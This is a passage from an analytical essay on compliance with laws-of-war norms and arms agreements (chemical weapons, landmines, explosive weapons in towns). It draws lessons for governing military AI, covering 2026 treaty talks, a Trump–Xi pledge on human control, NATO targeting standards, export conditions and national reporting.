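The issue a rule covered affected compliance about as much as reciprocity did. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, worst with those on the treatment of civilians, and second worst with those on prisoners of war. Morrow's explanation is that soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a surrendering enemy. When individuals break a rule, the other side cannot easily tell whether their government wanted them to, so it may retaliate by mistake, much like the accidents in the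 game. Armies also had a military reason to avoid gas, because it was awkward to use against troops with masks.

If this pattern holds, states should find it easier to comply with norms on fielding AI than with norms on using it. Senior officials would have to decide to field an autonomous weapon without a review, whereas a tired operator can approve a target without looking at it. A ministry could give headquarters some of that control by designing the software so that operators must open a second source before approving a target. Someone at headquarters would then have to change the program before an operator could skip the check.

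The data have important gaps. The researchers recorded the date of each side's first violation where they could, but each score covers a whole war, so the data do not show the full sequence of violations and responses. Some wars also left very few records. The data leave out wars within countries. Chilton points out in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book on the subject, that these have become more common than wars between countries.

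Chilton's main example shows how hard it is to separate the effect of reciprocity from other causes. In the Second World War, about 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. The Soviet Union had not ratified the relevant treaty, which fits Morrow's theory, but Nazi racial policy explains the difference at least as well.

Chilton adds that ratification is useful partly because it reveals what a government intends to do. Almost every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so membership is little guide to what any one state intends. States are still divided over the military AI texts, so a signature is better evidence of intent. It would become weaker evidence if governments pressed reluctant states to sign just to lengthen the list. However, these texts are not treaties, and Morrow's results do not show whether a political promise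 has the same effect as ratification.

The law also limits reciprocity. States party to Additional Protocol I may not attack civilians in reprisal, whatever the enemy has done. Many of the strongest responses in Morrow's data would be crimes today. A state could respond to a broken promise on AI by dropping a limit that the law doesn't require, such as an extra approval step, but it would still have to verify targets and take feasible precautions.

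### Three agreements and who checks them

Three weapons agreements use very different methods to find out whether members comply:

| Agreement | Binding? | Who checks | What they can find out | Usual response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | International inspectors | Whether stocks and plants match a state's declaration, and often what an attacker used | Investigation, loss of voting rights, sanctions by other states |
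| Landmine treaty | Yes | Members' own reports and a monitoring project run by campaigners | How many mines a state has destroyed, and whether it has laid new ones | Public criticism |
| Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas | No | A survey by a campaigners' research project | What governments say they have done | Public criticism |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest checks. Inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the convention, which gives chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none is known to have done so.

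Inspectors are much better at verifying what a state declares than at finding what it hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. Members did not suspend its voting rights until April 2021. In a repeated game, such a long delay gives a state more time to benefit from cheating before it is punished.

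Watching a state delete its military AI programs would achieve little, because the state could keep copies. Investigating an attack afterwards would be more useful, provided the army had kept its logs and was willing to hand them over.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, but it influenced American policy for a time, in ways that presidents could easily reverse. Norway had the United States remove the American mines stored there, the last of them in 2002. In 2014 President Obama limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. President Trump lifted the limit in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, then agreed in November 2024 to send such mines to Ukraine.

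Five members have also left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland. They gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which had laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and they did not want to give up mines while a dangerous neighbour was using them. This is close to the outcome worth 0 in the game. But Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable.

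The treaty requires six months' notice and does not let a state leave during a war, so the five countries had to act openly and early. Ukraine, which was already fighting, instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for that. An agreement on military AI could include a similar notice period. This would give rivals and partners time to respond to a state that leaves openly, but it would not prevent secret cheating.

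The declaration on explosive weapons, adopted in Dublin in November 2022, is the closest of the three to the military AI texts. It is not binding, and it asks states to change how their forces use bombs and shells in towns. Boillot (2025), in *An Assessment of Implementation of the Political Declaration*, reports that 32 of the 89 endorsing states answered a survey in 2025, although the declaration does not formally require national reports.

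Nearly all of the 32 states had named a contact person, but few had changed what their forces do. Foreign ministries often led the work, with little involvement from defence ministries. Austria had written a national plan, and Switzerland had made named offices responsible for each paragraph of the declaration. Many others cited their existing training and rules on international humanitarian law, even though the declaration is meant to go further. A state could easily report on the AI declaration in the same way, by citing the legal reviews it already carries out.

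Boillot works for a group that campaigns on the issue, and the states supplied the answers themselves. These answers also go out of date. The assessment lists the United States among the few countries that had begun to track civilian harm systematically, but the Pentagon cut the staff who do that work in 2025.

### Where governments stand on binding rules

No binding treaty on autonomous weapons is likely before 2028, when the expert group set up in November is due to finish its draft. The United States had wanted a longer process and proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). It would mostly leave each state to set its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian. The American position is self-interested but also has some logic, since a country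 that already reviews its weapons may doubt that a rival would accept equally strict checks.

Russia went further and resisted any formal negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also kept out observers, including the European Union. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans were looking for a compromise. Both countries opposed a binding mandate, but a softer text might satisfy only the United States.

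China's position is less clear. At A Coruña its delegation said that weapons should always remain under human control and that the United Nations should play its part, but it did not sign. Jin said this was because the principles were vague and could lock in the lead of Western countries while China was still catching up. In Geneva, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. A protocol may not constrain China much, because in 2022 it defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. One of its criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

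On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work.

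This promise is probably easy to keep because hardly any leader wants software to start a war. It resembles the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A "major" operation could still include thousands of attacks that nobody checked individually. In September, Trump and Xi had also agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel might do more for restraint than the promise if officials could use it to explain a malfunction quickly, because accidents would then be less likely to look like attacks.

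Supporters of a treaty disagree about how far to go. In October a group of 50 states, including France and Germany, called for negotiations in 2027, with 25 days of meetings and a draft protocol by the end of the year. But at the November conference, France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. Ukraine was open to a new protocol, although it depends on drones more than almost any other country.

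The ICRC argues for a treaty on moral grounds. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies crosses a "moral red line", however much the technology improves. Armed forces tend to take a different view, including in countries that support the REAIM texts. Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, said at A Coruña that the rule that a human must trigger a weapon no longer holds, even for conventional systems (Ermert, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

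Treaty supporters could avoid a Russian or American veto by negotiating among themselves outside the CCW, as the supporters of the landmine treaty did. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, says states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. It would bind only the countries that joined, and members with a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty might later leave. But it could restrain some outsiders, especially those that store weapons on members' territory or fight alongside members' forces.

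### What governments can do without a treaty

NATO has common standards for things like ammunition sizes and message formats. Members adopt them voluntarily, but an army that ignores a message format can't exchange messages with the others, so the standard needs little enforcement. A standard for careful targeting would need more, because an army that doesn't check its target lists can still share them just as quickly.

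NATO could build part of the check into the format. Each entry for a proposed target would have to include the software version, the independent sources behind the target and the name of the person who approved it, and the shared network would reject incomplete entries. An operator could still complete an entry carelessly, but investigators would have a record. Ermert notes that NATO uses Palantir's Maven Smart system, so the alliance could make some of these changes in one place.

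The threat of exclusion would work best on small and medium-sized members, which gain a great deal from joint operations. The other allies could hardly exclude the United States, which supplies much of the alliance's intelligence and airlift. If the United States refused the standard, they would probably still have to accept its target lists.

**Conditions on arms transfers.** Besides requiring licences from companies, an exporting government can ask the receiving government for promises. When the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, Ukraine promised not to use them in cities and to record where it fired them. An exporter of targeting software could ask the buyer to keep logs, train its operators and use the software only in conditions where it had passed its tests. Software, unlike shells, needs updates, so the exporter would also keep some influence after the sale.

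Exporters often hesitate to enforce such conditions. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 licences for arms exports to Israel, citing a clear risk of serious violations of IHL. It exempted parts for the shared F-35 fighter programme because stopping them could have disrupted other allies' aircraft. A buyer can also go to another seller, and may do so before the first has made a decision. Conditions are therefore strongest when several exporters agree on them and the buyer cannot easily make the product itself.

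**National reports.** The AI declaration already asks states to release "appropriate information". Experience with explosive weapons suggests asking for specific facts, so that a government can't answer by describing its general policy on IHL. Each state could use a common form to report how many AI systems it reviewed in the past year, how many it rejected or restricted, how often it waived a test and what share of operators completed their training. Small numbers might reveal something about a secret programme, so a state could report them in ranges.

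Ermert reports that some participants at A Coruña hoped for a shared database of accidents involving military AI. Armies would benefit from learning about one another's failures, but an enemy could exploit details such as a targeting program failing at dusk. States could publish the general type of failure and share the details only with allies that use the same software.

A ministry that has no testers needs help with capacity, because a rival's promise is no use to it. Afina found in the 2025 consultations that uneven access to expertise, data and infrastructure affects both how states see the risks of military AI and which rules they think they can apply. Richer states could open their test ranges to other states, lend them lawyers and engineers for weapons reviews, or pay for a regional laboratory.

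Such help would also partly answer the complaint that the rules favour countries already ahead. Donors could reward openness by requiring recipients to publish a basic report in return. They would have to choose recipients carefully, because better testing also makes weapons more effective, and an army with more accurate weapons may still attack the wrong people.
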